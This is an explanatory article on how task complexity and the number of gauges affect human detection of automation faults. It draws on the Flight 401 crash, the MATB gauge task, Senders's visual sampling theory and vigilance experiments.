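# How task complexity and the number of monitored gauges affect the detection of automation faults

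## What does monitoring automation involve, and what makes it complex?

Monitoring automation means watching a machine that does a job by itself and stepping in when it fails. Airline pilots do this for much of a flight, as do people who supervise drones, drive partly automated cars or run power plants from a control room. They mostly watch instruments such as round dials, vertical scales and numbers on a screen. The word "gauge" covers any of these that shows a changing value a person has to monitor. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, want to know how often people notice faults and how much worse they get at it as the work becomes more complex.

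### Eastern Air Lines Flight 401

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that had been in service for four months was approaching Miami from New York with 176 people aboard. The crew lowered the landing gear, but the green light that indicates the nose wheel is down and locked did not come on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the next eight minutes from the flight recorders, and the following account comes from its *Aircraft Accident Report, Eastern Air Lines, Inc., L-1011, N310EA* (1973).

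The pilots broke off the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and headed west over the Everglades to work on the problem. At 23:36 the captain told the first officer, who was flying, to switch on the autopilot. The first officer removed the lens of the faulty light and jammed it while putting it back. The captain tried to help with the lens, and sent the second officer down into a bay under the cockpit to look at the nose gear through an optical sight.

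At 23:37:24 the recorder registered a slight downward jolt. The captain may have pushed on the control wheel while turning to speak to the second officer. On this aircraft a push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of the two pitch computers was in use, was enough to release the "altitude hold" function. The autopilot stayed on but then only kept the nose at a steady angle. The normal signs of the change were small. A light below the windscreen went out, and the letters "ALT" vanished from each pilot's panel.

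About two minutes later, one or both pilots eased the throttles back. The NTSB believed they did this deliberately to slow down, and that they probably looked only at the airspeed indicators. With less thrust and nothing holding the altitude, the aircraft sank. At 23:40:38 a half-second chime sounded because the aircraft had strayed 250 feet from its selected altitude. Nobody mentioned the chime or corrected the descent. An air traffic controller saw a reading of 900 feet on the radar display, knew such readings were sometimes briefly wrong, and asked the crew how things were coming along. Seven seconds before impact the first officer said, "We did something to the altitude." The crash killed 99 people, and two more later died of their injuries.

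The NTSB gave the probable cause as the crew's failure to monitor the flight instruments during the last four minutes of the flight. The altimeters and the vertical speed indicators would both have shown the descent. Lack of flying experience does little to explain the failure, since the captain had 29,700 hours, though only 280 of them were on the L-1011.

Investigators found that nothing had broken before the crash except two bulbs in the landing-gear light. Whether the automation failed in such a case depends on how failure is defined. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue that researchers have defined the term too narrowly in some places and too broadly in others, and they use three aviation events to argue against the narrow definition. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Chiou (2024) replies that the concept also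 has limits when the boundaries of "the system" expand, and prefers to keep several definitions.

For studying detection, automation failure is best defined by function, as an occasion when the automation does not detect or correct a fault it was meant to handle, so a person must. Flight 401 fits this definition because the crew had set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet and it was no longer doing so. Someone who reserves the term for broken equipment would call the whole accident human error, but the altimeter reading is the same under either definition, and a person still has to check it.

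The crew's lapse was also an ordinary one. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on complacency (a disputed term for such cases), cites an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. Failure to monitor was the main problem in those incidents, most often because of distraction by another task. Pilots choose which incidents to report, so the proportions may not hold for flying in general.

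### The gauge task of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery

Researchers can't rerun a crash with fewer instruments, so they need a task that they can repeat and alter. Many have used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a computer simulation of cockpit work. Comstock and Arnegard (1992) built the original at NASA for desktop computers and for people who are not pilots, and described it in *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research*. The person does four tasks on one screen: watching gauges and warning lights, keeping a drifting target centred with a joystick (the "tracking" task), pumping fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and retuning radios in response to spoken messages. Vogl et al. (2024) describe the same four tasks in a current version.

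In NASA's original version of the task, the person monitored the gauges unaided. Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, rewrote the software so that the computer could monitor the gauges, and could also fail to do so at moments the experimenter had scripted. The task took its standard form in the second part of that work, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992).

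Four vertical scales show the temperature and pressure of two engines. Each pointer moves constantly, normally staying within one mark of the middle of its scale. A fault is an occasional shift, up or down, in the centre of a pointer's movement. If the pointer keeps swinging as widely around its new centre, its new range partly overlaps the old one, so a faulty pointer can look normal at a quick glance.

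The computer usually detects the shift in a gauge's pointer. A red light above the gauges comes on, the response keys stop working, and the computer corrects the fault in four seconds. When the automation fails, the red light stays off and a green "OK" light stays on, and the person must press the key for that gauge. After a correct press, the pointer returns to the middle and stays still for 1.5 seconds. If nobody presses the key within ten seconds of the shift, the software resets the pointer and records a miss.

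As on Flight 401, no alarm signals that the automation has failed. The signs are a pointer in the wrong place and a red light that should be on but isn't. Unlike an altimeter, the gauge corrects itself after ten seconds, so a person who was busy elsewhere may never learn that a fault occurred.

The ten-second limit is a convention. Comstock and Arnegard left the limit to the experimenter, and *An Updated Version of the U.S. Air Force Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Miller, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) documents a version that also has an adjustable duration for automation failures. A person who gets to a faulty gauge after twelve seconds would score a miss under a ten-second limit but a success under a fifteen-second one, so detection rates from studies with different limits are not directly comparable.

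Reliability is the share of faults that the automation handles correctly. Parasuraman and colleagues scripted 16 faults into every ten minutes, four on each gauge, half of them upward shifts and half downward. In their high-reliability condition, the computer caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%), leaving two for the person. In the low-reliability condition, it caught 9 (56.25%), leaving seven. Real autopilots are much more reliable than even the high-reliability condition, and a person supervising one may wait years for a failure, compared with an average of five minutes in that condition.

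Safety depends on both the automation's reliability and the person's detection rate. If the automation handles a share *r* of the faults and the person catches a share *d* of the rest, together they catch *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*. Suppose a person detects half of all automation failures. On average, 15 of 16 faults get corrected when reliability is 87.5%, and 12.5 of 16 when it is 56.25%. The person's performance is the same in both cases, but readers couldn't see that if a study published only the combined figure.

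### Hits, misses and false alarms

A *hit* is a correct key press within the time allowed after an automation failure. A *miss* is a failure with no correct key press in that time. A *false alarm* is a key press when no fault is present. The *detection rate*, or hit rate, is the number of hits divided by the number of failures. If an experiment contains only one failure, the detection rate is the share of people who report it. *Response time* is the time from the start of the fault to the correct key press. Parasuraman and colleagues measured it to a tenth of a second and separately recorded the rare cases in which a person noticed a fault but pressed the key for another gauge.

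Only hits have a response time. Detections that would have come after the time limit count as misses and are left out of the average. A group can therefore have a reasonably fast mean response time and still miss many faults, so response time and miss rate need to be read together.

The detection rate can also be a coarse measure. If only two failures occur in ten minutes, one person's rate for that period can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Researchers need long sessions or many participants to get a steadier estimate.

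Detection rate alone can mislead, because anyone can reach 100% by pressing every key all the time. Arnegard (1991), in *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload*, explains this trade-off using signal detection theory, the standard account of how people decide whether a faint or uncertain signal is present. The more readily people report a signal, the more signals they catch and the more false alarms they raise. How readily they report one depends on how common signals are, the consequences of each kind of error, and their experience and temperament.

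In a hypothetical session, two people monitor an automated system for 200 ten-second intervals. The automation fails in 20 of them and works normally in the other 180.

| | Eager monitor | Cautious monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 20 failures) | 18 | 14 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False alarms (of 180 quiet intervals) | 90 | 9 |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 5% |
| Share of presses that were right | 17% | 61% |

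The eager monitor has a much higher detection rate, but also presses in half of the intervals where nothing is wrong, and five presses in six are mistaken. Signal detection theory separates the willingness to press from the ability to tell a faulty gauge from a normal one. It measures that ability as *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The eager monitor's *d′* is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. The cautious monitor's is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.17, so the cautious monitor is clearly better at telling faults from normal readings.

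When a detection rate falls after a change to the task, people may have become worse at seeing faults, or only more hesitant to press the key. Researchers need the false-alarm rate to distinguish between these explanations. Because pointers move continuously, with no natural division into intervals, researchers must also decide how much fault-free time counts as one opportunity for a false alarm, and the rate depends on that decision.

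### Three meanings of "complexity"

Papers on monitoring call a task complex for at least three different reasons, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

The *number of gauges* is how many separate instruments a person must watch, with everything else held equal. On Flight 401, the altimeter, vertical speed indicator and airspeed indicator all mattered, but of these the pilots apparently read only the airspeed indicator.

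*Display difficulty* is how much perception, memory or reasoning it takes to tell a normal reading from a faulty one on a single instrument. An altimeter reading of 900 feet is easy to recognize as abnormal when the aircraft should be at 2,000 feet, provided that someone looks. The disappearance of three letters from a panel is much harder to notice, because the person has to remember that they were there. The change would have been harder still to detect on the L-1011 if the crew had engaged the other of its two autopilots (the NTSB thought that they had not). A push of 15 to 20 pounds would then have released altitude hold while the first officer's panel still displayed "ALT".

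*Concurrent tasks* are other work a person does while monitoring. Here, they were dealing with the jammed lens, talking with the second officer and handling the radio calls.

An experimenter can change any one of these while leaving the others largely the same. Concurrent tasks are the easiest to isolate in the MATB, because the revised software lets the experimenter remove whole windows from the screen. The same four gauges, with the same faults, can then appear alone or alongside tracking and fuel management. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used a comparison of this kind and found detection very efficient when the gauges were the only task. The separation is imperfect because adding fuel management also adds gauges, in the form of tank levels that rise and fall. To increase display difficulty, an experimenter could keep the four gauges and the other tasks the same but make the pointer's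 shift smaller, so that more of its faulty range overlaps the normal one.

An experimenter can't change the number of gauges without also changing the total number of faults or the rate per gauge. Suppose the experimenter doubles the four MATB gauges to eight. At four faults per gauge, there are now 32 faults in ten minutes instead of 16, and at 87.5% reliability the person has four automation failures to catch instead of two. If the experimenter holds the total at 16 instead, each gauge has half as many faults as before, and the automation fails on any given gauge about once in 40 minutes instead of once in 20.

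Going from four gauges to eight also changes the layout. Eight gauges at the old size and spacing take up more of the screen, so the eyes have farther to travel between them. Fitting them into the old space makes each one smaller and perhaps harder to read, which changes the display difficulty. People also have eight response keys to choose from instead of four, so they may take longer to find the right one, or press the wrong one more often, even if they notice the fault just as soon. A single key for all the gauges would remove that problem, but the experimenter would no longer know which gauge the person had seen go wrong.

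## How do people divide their gaze among several gauges?

The eye sees fine detail only in a small area at the centre of gaze, so a person watching several gauges has to look at them one after another. Researchers call this *sampling*. While the person looks at one gauge, another can go wrong. A pointer that swings quickly needs more looks than one that hardly moves, so doubling the number of gauges does not necessarily halve the looks that each one gets. John Senders, who began studying the problem in the 1950s, built an influential theory of monitoring on this difference in how often gauges need to be checked.

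### Senders's sampling rule

Senders took the rule from communications engineering. Under the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, an engineer must measure a varying signal at least 2*W* times a second to reconstruct it completely. *W* is the signal's bandwidth, the highest frequency in its movement, in hertz (cycles per second). A pointer whose fastest swing takes two seconds, out and back, has a bandwidth of 0.5 Hz and needs one look a second. With fewer looks, the pointer could swing out and return without anyone seeing it.

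Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, turned this into an estimate of how much of a person's time each gauge takes up. They assumed that a look lasts longer when the person has to read the gauge more precisely. The share of time that one gauge needs is then

2*W* × (*K* log₂(*A*/*E*) + *C*)

Here *A* is the typical size of the pointer's swings and *E* is the error the person can tolerate, so log₂(*A*/*E*) is the information in one reading, in bits. *K* is the time it takes to absorb one bit, and *C* covers the time to move the eyes. A designer can add up these shares over the whole panel. If the total is below 1, the person has time left for another gauge.

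Senders and colleagues used earlier studies to estimate that an average look at an aircraft-style instrument takes about 0.4 seconds, including the eye movement, which allows at most 2.5 looks a second. A panel whose bandwidths add up to 1.20 Hz needs 2.4 looks a second, so it takes up 96% of the person's time. The number of gauges matters in this model only because each gauge adds its bandwidth to the total. A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.48 Hz takes 38% of the person's time and a gauge of 0.03 Hz takes 2.4%, so sixteen of the slow gauges take as much time as one fast one.

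The model also explains how a person working hard can still miss things. Senders and colleagues treated attention as a single channel with a queue. If two gauges need checking at the same moment, one has to wait, and the person may miss whatever happens on it in the meantime. The queue grows when each look takes longer or the gauges need checking more often.

The sampling theorem doesn't quite fit the task, because the person usually only has to know whether a pointer has passed a limit, not reconstruct its every movement. Senders and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that how often people look at each gauge should still be proportional to its bandwidth if all the pointers swing equally widely and all the limits are equally far from the middle, which was roughly true of their experiments.

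### Why the four-dial and six-dial results differ

Senders ran the first main test in 1954. Five undergraduates watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, pressing a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes. The dials had bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz. A straight line described how many glances a second each dial received, as Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) recount in *Visual sampling processes revisited*:

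glance rate = 0.05 + 2.44*W*

The slope was close to the 2 that the theorem predicts. In the 1960s, Senders and colleagues tried six dials, with five high school students as observers. The three slower dials had bandwidths of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.12 Hz, and the three faster ones had 0.20, 0.32 and 0.48 Hz. Glances again rose in a straight line with bandwidth, but the line for the combined six-dial experiments was much flatter:

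glance rate = 0.18 + 0.61*W*

The students looked at the slow dials more often than the theorem requires and at the fast dials less often. We can't conclude from the comparison that the two extra dials overwhelmed them, because several other things changed too.

The two slopes are probably not directly comparable. When a person looks at the same dial twice in a row, a film of the eyes shows a single long glance. This hides more looks at fast dials than at slow ones. The 0.48 Hz dial had 40% of the panel's total bandwidth, so by Senders's reasoning 40% of the looks at it should have directly followed another look at it. In the main six-dial experiment, three students glanced at it 0.49 times a second on average. Correcting for the hidden looks raises this to 0.82, not far below the predicted 0.96. The same correction raises the slope for that experiment to 1.34, which Senders and colleagues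 compared with 2.4 for four dials. The four-dial line adds up to 3.1 looks a second across the whole panel, more than they estimated a person can manage, which suggests that it already includes the correction.

The two panels also had different dials. Both sets of bandwidths add up to 1.20 Hz, so by the theory the panels were equally demanding, but the six-dial panel included two very slow dials. By the theorem, the 0.03 Hz dial needs a look about once every 17 seconds, but the students looked at it about every four and a half. Senders and colleagues suspected that the students were forgetting its last reading. A person becomes less sure of a reading as the pointer moves and as the memory of it fades, and fading memory affects slow dials just as much as fast ones. Rechecking the slow dials then leaves less time for the others. If so, replacing the slow dials with two fast ones might have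 produced quite a different line.

The pointers' movements also mattered. In the main six-dial experiment each signal was a sum of many sine waves, and the pointers swung like pendulums, which made them easier to predict. Senders and colleagues repeated the experiment with filtered random noise. They had analysed only two students when they wrote their report, but the slope for these two was steeper and closer to the theoretical value. The students said the new signals were much harder, and they spent only about 0.5% of their time looking away from the dials, compared with about 5% in the other experiments. The four-dial group also had 30 hours of practice and the six-dial group about ten before the first recordings. Experiments that change little besides the number of displays are a better guide to the effect of that number.

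During one student's recording in the six-dial experiment, an equipment fault cut the signal to the 0.48 Hz dial, and its pointer stayed still. The student had learned over about ten hours that this was the busiest dial. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, 12 in the second and 5 in the fourth, and by the tenth minute she had stopped looking at it. She divided the freed time fairly evenly among the other five dials.

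This evidence comes from one person on one occasion, but it bears directly on supervising automation. When an autopilot holds an aircraft at 2,000 feet, the altimeter's pointer stays still. If people learn within minutes to stop looking at a pointer that doesn't move, good automation will lead them to neglect the gauges that would reveal its failure.

### Do people look on a schedule or when something happens?

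The bandwidth rule gives an average number of looks but doesn't explain what prompts each one. Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020), in *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, distinguish three models in Senders's work, which Bakay (2022) defines briefly in *Effect of gaze-contingent windows on visual sampling*. In the *periodic* model, a person looks at each gauge at regular intervals, at a rate of twice its bandwidth. In the *random constrained* model, the person looks at gauges at random, with a set probability for each. In the *conditional* model, the person remembers where each pointer was, estimates when it might reach its limit, and returns by then.

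Senders and colleagues worked out several versions of the conditional model. In one of them, a person sees a pointer at distance *Y* from its average position and wants to know how long they can safely look elsewhere. The pointer's position a little later is correlated with its position now, and this correlation, *ρ*, falls from 1 towards 0 as time passes. The best guess for the later position is *ρY*. The uncertainty around that guess has a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 − *ρ*²), where *σ* is the standard deviation of the pointer's movement as a whole. The person should look again when

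*ρY* + *nσ*√(1 − *ρ*²) = *L*

where *L* is the limit and *n* depends on how much risk of missing a crossing the person accepts. A pointer already at its limit needs another look at once. As an example, take a limit 1.5 standard deviations from the average, a risk of about 2% (*n* = 2) and a correlation that decays exponentially. A pointer halfway to the limit then needs another look after roughly a fifth of the time that is safe for a pointer in the middle.

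Testing the conditional model requires recording gaze and pointer positions at the same time, which Senders could not do. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter did so half a century later. They showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of six moving dials, with the same bandwidths Senders had used, while an eye tracker recorded gaze 2,000 times a second. The students pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a dashed line on its dial.

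The average glance rates were almost the same as in the 1960s. The fitted line was 0.21 + 0.61*W* in the first video and 0.19 + 0.68*W* by the seventh. Senders believed his theory applied only to skilled observers who had learned each signal's bandwidth, but these students had practised for only 20 seconds, on a single dial. Since they produced the same pattern almost immediately, they must have been relying on something they could see.

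The eye-tracking data indicate that the students' gaze depended on where each pointer was and how fast it was moving at that moment. The students were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the line as when it was 45° away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers, whether these were moving towards the line or away from it. When a pointer on a slow dial briefly reached about 40° a second, it drew about as much gaze as a pointer on a fast dial moving at that speed. A person who followed a fixed schedule, or looked around at random with set probabilities, would not have responded to these momentary changes.

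### How many crossings did people catch?

In the 2018 experiment, the students caught 47.5% of crossings in the first video and 51.2% in the last. They caught 31% on the slowest dial and at least 46.6% on each of the others.

The figure of about a half is a poor guide to how many faults people notice on a real panel, because a press could count as a hit by chance. Eisma and colleagues counted a hit if the student pressed the space bar within half a second before or after a crossing, and crossings occurred about once a second. If crossings were randomly spaced, up to 63% of presses made without looking would have counted as hits. Because one key served all six dials, a press meant for one dial could count as a hit on another. Conditions scored the same way are easier to compare.

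The low score on the slowest dial has at least two possible explanations. The students looked at it less often, and a slow pointer does little to attract the eye. The scoring was also stricter for slow pointers. At its average speed of about 6° a second, the slowest pointer travelled only 3° in half a second, while the fastest travelled about 22°. A student who saw the slow pointer reach the line but misjudged the moment by a second scored a miss. In the MATB gauge task, which has a ten-second limit, the same misjudgement would make no difference.

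If the students were noticing movement in their peripheral vision, they should do worse when that vision is blocked. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, tested this with 33 students and the same videos, cut to 60 seconds. Each student watched all seven videos both in full view and through a round window that followed their gaze. The window was slightly larger than one dial, so it hid the other dials and blocked peripheral vision, which is poor at detail but good at detecting movement.

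| | Full view | Peripheral vision blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Crossings caught | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| Slope of glance rate against bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Presses per second | 0.592 | 0.374 |
| False presses per second | 0.117 | 0.059 |

With peripheral vision blocked, pointer speed no longer affected where the students looked, and they divided their glances almost evenly between fast and slow dials. They also stayed longer on each dial, perhaps because nothing elsewhere drew their attention. They were still somewhat more likely to be looking at a pointer when it was near its line, probably because they stayed on a dial once they saw a crossing was close.

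Detection fell partly because the students pressed the key less readily. With the window, they pressed less often and made about half as many false presses. About 84% of their presses were right, compared with 80% in full view. Pressing more often would mostly have meant guessing, though, because a person who can see only one dial has no direct evidence about the other five.

### Salience, effort, expectancy and value

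Researchers often combine these influences in a model called SEEV, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues introduced in the early 2000s. The letters stand for the four things that determine how likely a person is to look at a place:

- *Salience* is how much it stands out, for example because it moves or flashes.
- *Effort* is how far the eyes or head have to move to reach it. More effort makes a look less likely.
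- *Expectancy* is how often the person expects something to change there. Senders's bandwidth is the usual measure.
- *Value* is how much it matters, or how costly it would be to miss something.

Senders explained his results by expectancy alone. He spaced the dials widely and gave them thin pointers so that people could not read them from the corner of the eye. This seems not to have been enough, since people can still notice a pointer moving when they can't read its position. When all the dials were visible, the students in the 2023 study looked more often at the fast ones, but most of that preference disappeared when they could no longer see the other dials move. A large part of what looks like learned expectancy in such experiments is therefore salience. Expectancy and salience are hard to separate in ordinary viewing, because a pointer with a high bandwidth also moves faster and stands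 out more.

Expectancy still played some part. Even with peripheral vision blocked, the students' preference for fast dials grew within each one-minute video, so they were learning something about which dials were busy. They had little chance to learn more, because the dials changed places from one video to the next. Senders's observers, by contrast, had many hours of practice. Salience can't explain why the student with the dead dial kept returning to it for several minutes although nothing on it moved. Pilots and control-room staff, who see the same panel every day, may rely on expectancy much more than these students did. Eisma and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with hours of practice on a single layout, which would help to test this.

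Both replications also varied how much effort looking took by rearranging the dials. In 2018, when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel, the slope of glance rate against bandwidth was 1.00 and the students caught 52.9% of crossings. In the layout that required the most eye movement, with the fastest dials in opposite corners, the slope was 0.44 and they caught 48.1%. People seem to avoid long eye movements, but a habit of looking at the middle would produce much the same pattern. Even when the window let students see only one dial at a time, the slope was higher with the fastest dials in the middle (0.29) than in the layout that required the most eye movement (−0.04), which also fits either explanation.

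These experiments can't assess the value part of SEEV, because every dial mattered equally. In 1950, Paul Fitts and colleagues published recordings of where 40 pilots looked during landing approaches, and argued that the number of looks at an instrument showed how important it was to the flight. Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots might simply have looked at the instruments that moved most. Nobody could check this, because Fitts and colleagues had not recorded the instrument readings. Michael Fleetwood provided some more direct evidence by offering different numbers of points for detections on different dials. As Eisma and colleagues report, the points affected how long people looked at each dial, though each of Fleetwood's three experiments had only five participants.

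On Flight 401, the altimeter had very high value because it would have shown the descent, and looking at it took little effort because it was directly in front of each pilot. But the crew believed the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet and had no reason to expect a change. The descent was gradual at first, so salience was probably low too. SEEV can't explain why that crew didn't look, but under the model, a vital instrument that is easy to look at can still attract few looks. Wickens and Jason McCarley therefore advise designers to make the most important events the most salient and to place busy instruments close together.

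### An illustration: from looks to detections

The dial experiments mostly concern events that last only a moment. A failure in the MATB gauge task lasts ten seconds, so a person who is looking elsewhere when it begins still has time to find it. A simple calculation with invented values illustrates how the number of gauges could affect their chance of doing so.

Suppose a person spends a share *p* of their time on *N* gauges, in looks of *d* seconds each, and picks a gauge at random for every look. They make *p*/*d* looks a second, and each gauge receives *p*/(*Nd*) of them. Over *T* seconds, a gauge that has failed gets an average of *pT*/(*Nd*) looks. If the looks arrive at random, the chance of no look at all is exp(−*pT*/(*Nd*)), and so

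chance of at least one look = 1 − exp(−*pT*/(*Nd*))

With a ten-second limit and half-second looks, the results are as follows.

| Share of time on the gauges | 4 gauges | 8 gauges |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 92% |
| 50% | 92% | 71% |
| 20% | 63% | 39% |

Doubling the number of gauges lowers detection by about 7 percentage points for someone who only monitors gauges, but by 24 points for someone who can spend only a fifth of their time on them. The full-time monitor looks at each gauge more than twice in ten seconds, even with eight gauges. In the formula, doubling the gauges has the same effect as halving the time spent on them, so an experiment that adds gauges while people have plenty of spare time may find little difference. Spending little time on the gauges isn't necessarily a mistake, because a person with reliable automation may have better uses for that time.

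Some of the formula's assumptions are clearly too simple. For example, it assumes that people choose gauges at random, but someone who checked them in strict order would do better. If they spent a fifth of their time on the gauges, they would check each of four gauges once every ten seconds and find every failure just within the limit. With eight gauges, a full round would take 20 seconds and they would find half of the failures. Adding gauges would then lower detection by 50 percentage points instead of 24. An orderly scan therefore improves detection in both cases but makes the effect of the number of gauges larger.

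The formula also assumes that one look is enough, although a faulty MATB pointer can look normal at a quick glance. If each look has a chance *q* of revealing the fault, *p* in the formula becomes *pq*. A fault that people recognize in only half of their looks therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of gauges. The formula also assumes that looks don't get longer when there are more gauges, that every gauge gets the same number of looks, and that the person always presses the right key in time.

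Peripheral vision can also make looks less random, because a failed gauge can attract the eye. Suppose a failed gauge is three times as likely to get the next look as any other gauge, which is at the upper end of what the 2018 experiment found for pointers near their line. A person who spends a fifth of their time on the gauges would then find 86% of failures with four gauges and 70% with eight, instead of 63% and 39%. Doubling the gauges would therefore lower detection by 16 percentage points instead of 24. But this assumes the person can see the fault from the corner of their eye. A MATB pointer is always moving, so a person looking at another gauge may well not notice that its centre has shifted, and detection would then be closer to 63% and 39%.

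## Does adding more gauges lower the detection of faults?

Adding gauges makes people slower to find a fault. They may also miss more faults, depending largely on how long each fault stays visible. The best evidence comes from experiments on *vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period. People in these experiments watched 4 to 36 symbols on a screen for hours at a time. Few if any experiments have changed only the number of gauges while automation handled most of the faults, so we partly have to infer how adding gauges affects the detection of automation failures.

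### Six symbols and thirty-six

Vigilance research began with radar in the Second World War, when British aircrews hunting German submarines missed more and more of the blips on their screens as a patrol went on. Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory, where accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind. Researchers call this decline a *vigilance decrement*, and they use the same term when people still detect the signals but take longer to find them.

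The early tasks mostly had a single display and faint, brief signals. Jack Adams and colleagues at the University of Illinois doubted that the results applied to newer military systems, in which an operator watched many symbols and a signal stayed on the screen for some time. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) summarized nine experiments on displays of this kind.

In 1961, Adams, Herbert Stenson and John Humes ran the main comparison of different numbers of displays. Sixty people watched a simulated air-defence screen for three hours, half with 6 symbols and half with 36. Each symbol stood for an aircraft and carried the letter G. About once every five minutes, one G changed to an F for up to 20 seconds, and the person had to report which aircraft had changed.

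People detected nearly every signal with either 6 or 36 symbols, but took longer with 36. (*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes the detection level in Adams's experiments as "far from perfect", which seems to conflict with Adams's own figures.) People who only had to report the change also responded somewhat more slowly as the session went on, and this trend was much the same with 6 symbols as with 36. The slowing did not exceed two seconds over a whole session in any of the nine experiments, and Adams thought it too small to matter for most systems.

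Two further experiments show roughly how much slower people are with more symbols. In each, 12 people did ten three-hour sessions, with 6 symbols in one experiment and 36 in the other. Signals now came once a minute. The researchers separately measured how long people took to lift a hand from a rest button and how long the hand then took to reach the response button. People took roughly three times as long to lift their hand with 36 symbols as with 6, but the movement to the response button took about half a second in both experiments. The extra delay therefore came from finding the signal, not from responding to it.

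People monitoring 36 symbols got faster with practice over about the first seven days, whereas people monitoring 6 showed no reliable change from day to day. A single-session experiment may therefore overstate how much a crowded display slows people who use it every day. However, the groups were small, and the results for 6 and 36 symbols come from separate experiments.

### Four, eight and sixteen radar targets

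A later experiment more closely resembled supervising automation. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977) tested 48 male students on a simulated air traffic control screen for two hours. Three equal groups watched 4, 8 or 16 aircraft, each labeled with its identity, altitude and speed. The students had to detect the number 999 in place of an altitude, which they were told was a malfunction the computerized radar had not detected. This was in effect an automation failure, although the students never saw the computer handle a fault by itself.

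A signal appeared about every three minutes and stayed for up to a minute. Each student had 40 signals to find, and together they missed one of 1,920. Response times differed much more. The first two rows of the table come from the experiment, and the last two apply the random-scanning formula from the previous section to a person who only looks at the aircraft, spending half a second on each.

| | 4 aircraft | 8 aircraft | 16 aircraft |
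|---|---|---|---|
| Signals per aircraft per hour | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Average response time | 2.5 s | 3.7 s | 7.6 s |
| Average wait by the formula | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
| Share found within ten seconds by the formula | 99% | 92% | 71% |

The predicted waits are close to the measured times. Some of that is luck, because the half-second length of each look was an invented value and the measured times include pressing a button. Still, the match suggests that the students mostly searched the screen one aircraft at a time, and that the search took longer when there were more aircraft. The difference between 4 and 8 aircraft was too small to be statistically reliable. Thackray and colleagues compared their results with three earlier experiments that used four to eight symbols and found an average response time of 3.4 seconds across all of them, with little variation.

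Detection rates also depend on the time limit. With a one-minute limit, the formula predicts that people will find 99.9% of signals among 16 aircraft, which is consistent with the single miss. With the ten-second limit of the MATB gauge task, people scanning the same way would miss more than a quarter of them. When a study reports almost no misses with many displays, the reason may only be that people had plenty of time.

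In an experiment reported in *Effects of Multiple-Signal Discrimination on Vigilance Performance and Perceived Workload*, observers monitored one, two or four indicators on a simulated aircraft display. Correct detections declined with each increase in the number of indicators, and observers rated their workload higher.

The size of that decline depended on the kind of judgement. To recognize a signal, observers compared either things visible at the same moment or what they saw with a standard held in memory. Adding indicators caused a larger decline when everything was visible at once, even though judgements from memory are usually more demanding. Measuring how hard one gauge is to read and multiplying by the number of gauges therefore won't predict the effect of adding more.

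### Lapses of attention or a slower scan?

Thackray and colleagues compared different numbers of aircraft because Howell, Johnston and Goldstein had reported a much larger vigilance decrement in 1966 than Adams ever found. Their observers watched 4, 8, 16 or 32 symbols on a grid for 100 minutes and pressed a button whenever a symbol appeared or disappeared. Responses slowed in every condition, but by far the most with 32 symbols and infrequent signals, where the average response time rose from 8 to 22 seconds. The longest delays grew from 24 to 46 seconds, while the shortest did not change. The observers seemed to respond as quickly as ever most of the time but to lose attention more and more often, rather than to slow down steadily.

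The 1977 experiment produced a milder version of the same pattern. Only the group with 16 aircraft slowed over the two hours. The students' slowest response in each half-hour rose from an average of 17 seconds in the first half-hour to 23 in the last, while their fastest showed no reliable change. Thackray and colleagues concluded that lapses of attention had probably become more frequent.

But a slightly slower scan would produce almost the same figures. When people search at random, they sometimes find a signal at once and sometimes look everywhere else first, so their waits vary widely even if their attention never lapses. Each student had ten signals per half-hour. If the waits follow the random-scanning formula, the longest of ten should average 2.9 times the mean wait and the shortest a tenth of it. If a student looks at the aircraft a little less often and the mean wait rises from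 6 to 8 seconds, the expected longest wait rises from 17.6 to 23.4 seconds, and the shortest from 0.6 to 0.8, a change too small to notice. An increase in the long delays but not the short ones is therefore weak evidence for lapses.

The other measurements didn't show whether the students were scanning slowly or occasionally staring blankly. Electrodes near the eye detected closures during the wait for a response in two students with 4 aircraft, four with 8 and six with 16. These closures averaged 2.4 seconds, too short to explain delays of around 20 seconds. Heart rate, skin conductance, body movement and ratings of boredom changed over the session by similar amounts in all three groups. A camera or eye tracker aimed at the students might have distinguished the two possibilities.

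A slight slowing can't explain the 1966 result, where the average delay nearly tripled. That task also required more memory, because noticing that a symbol has vanished means remembering that it was there, and 32 symbols are harder to remember than 4. Adding symbols made each change harder to find and to recognize, and the results don't show how much each difficulty contributed to the delay.

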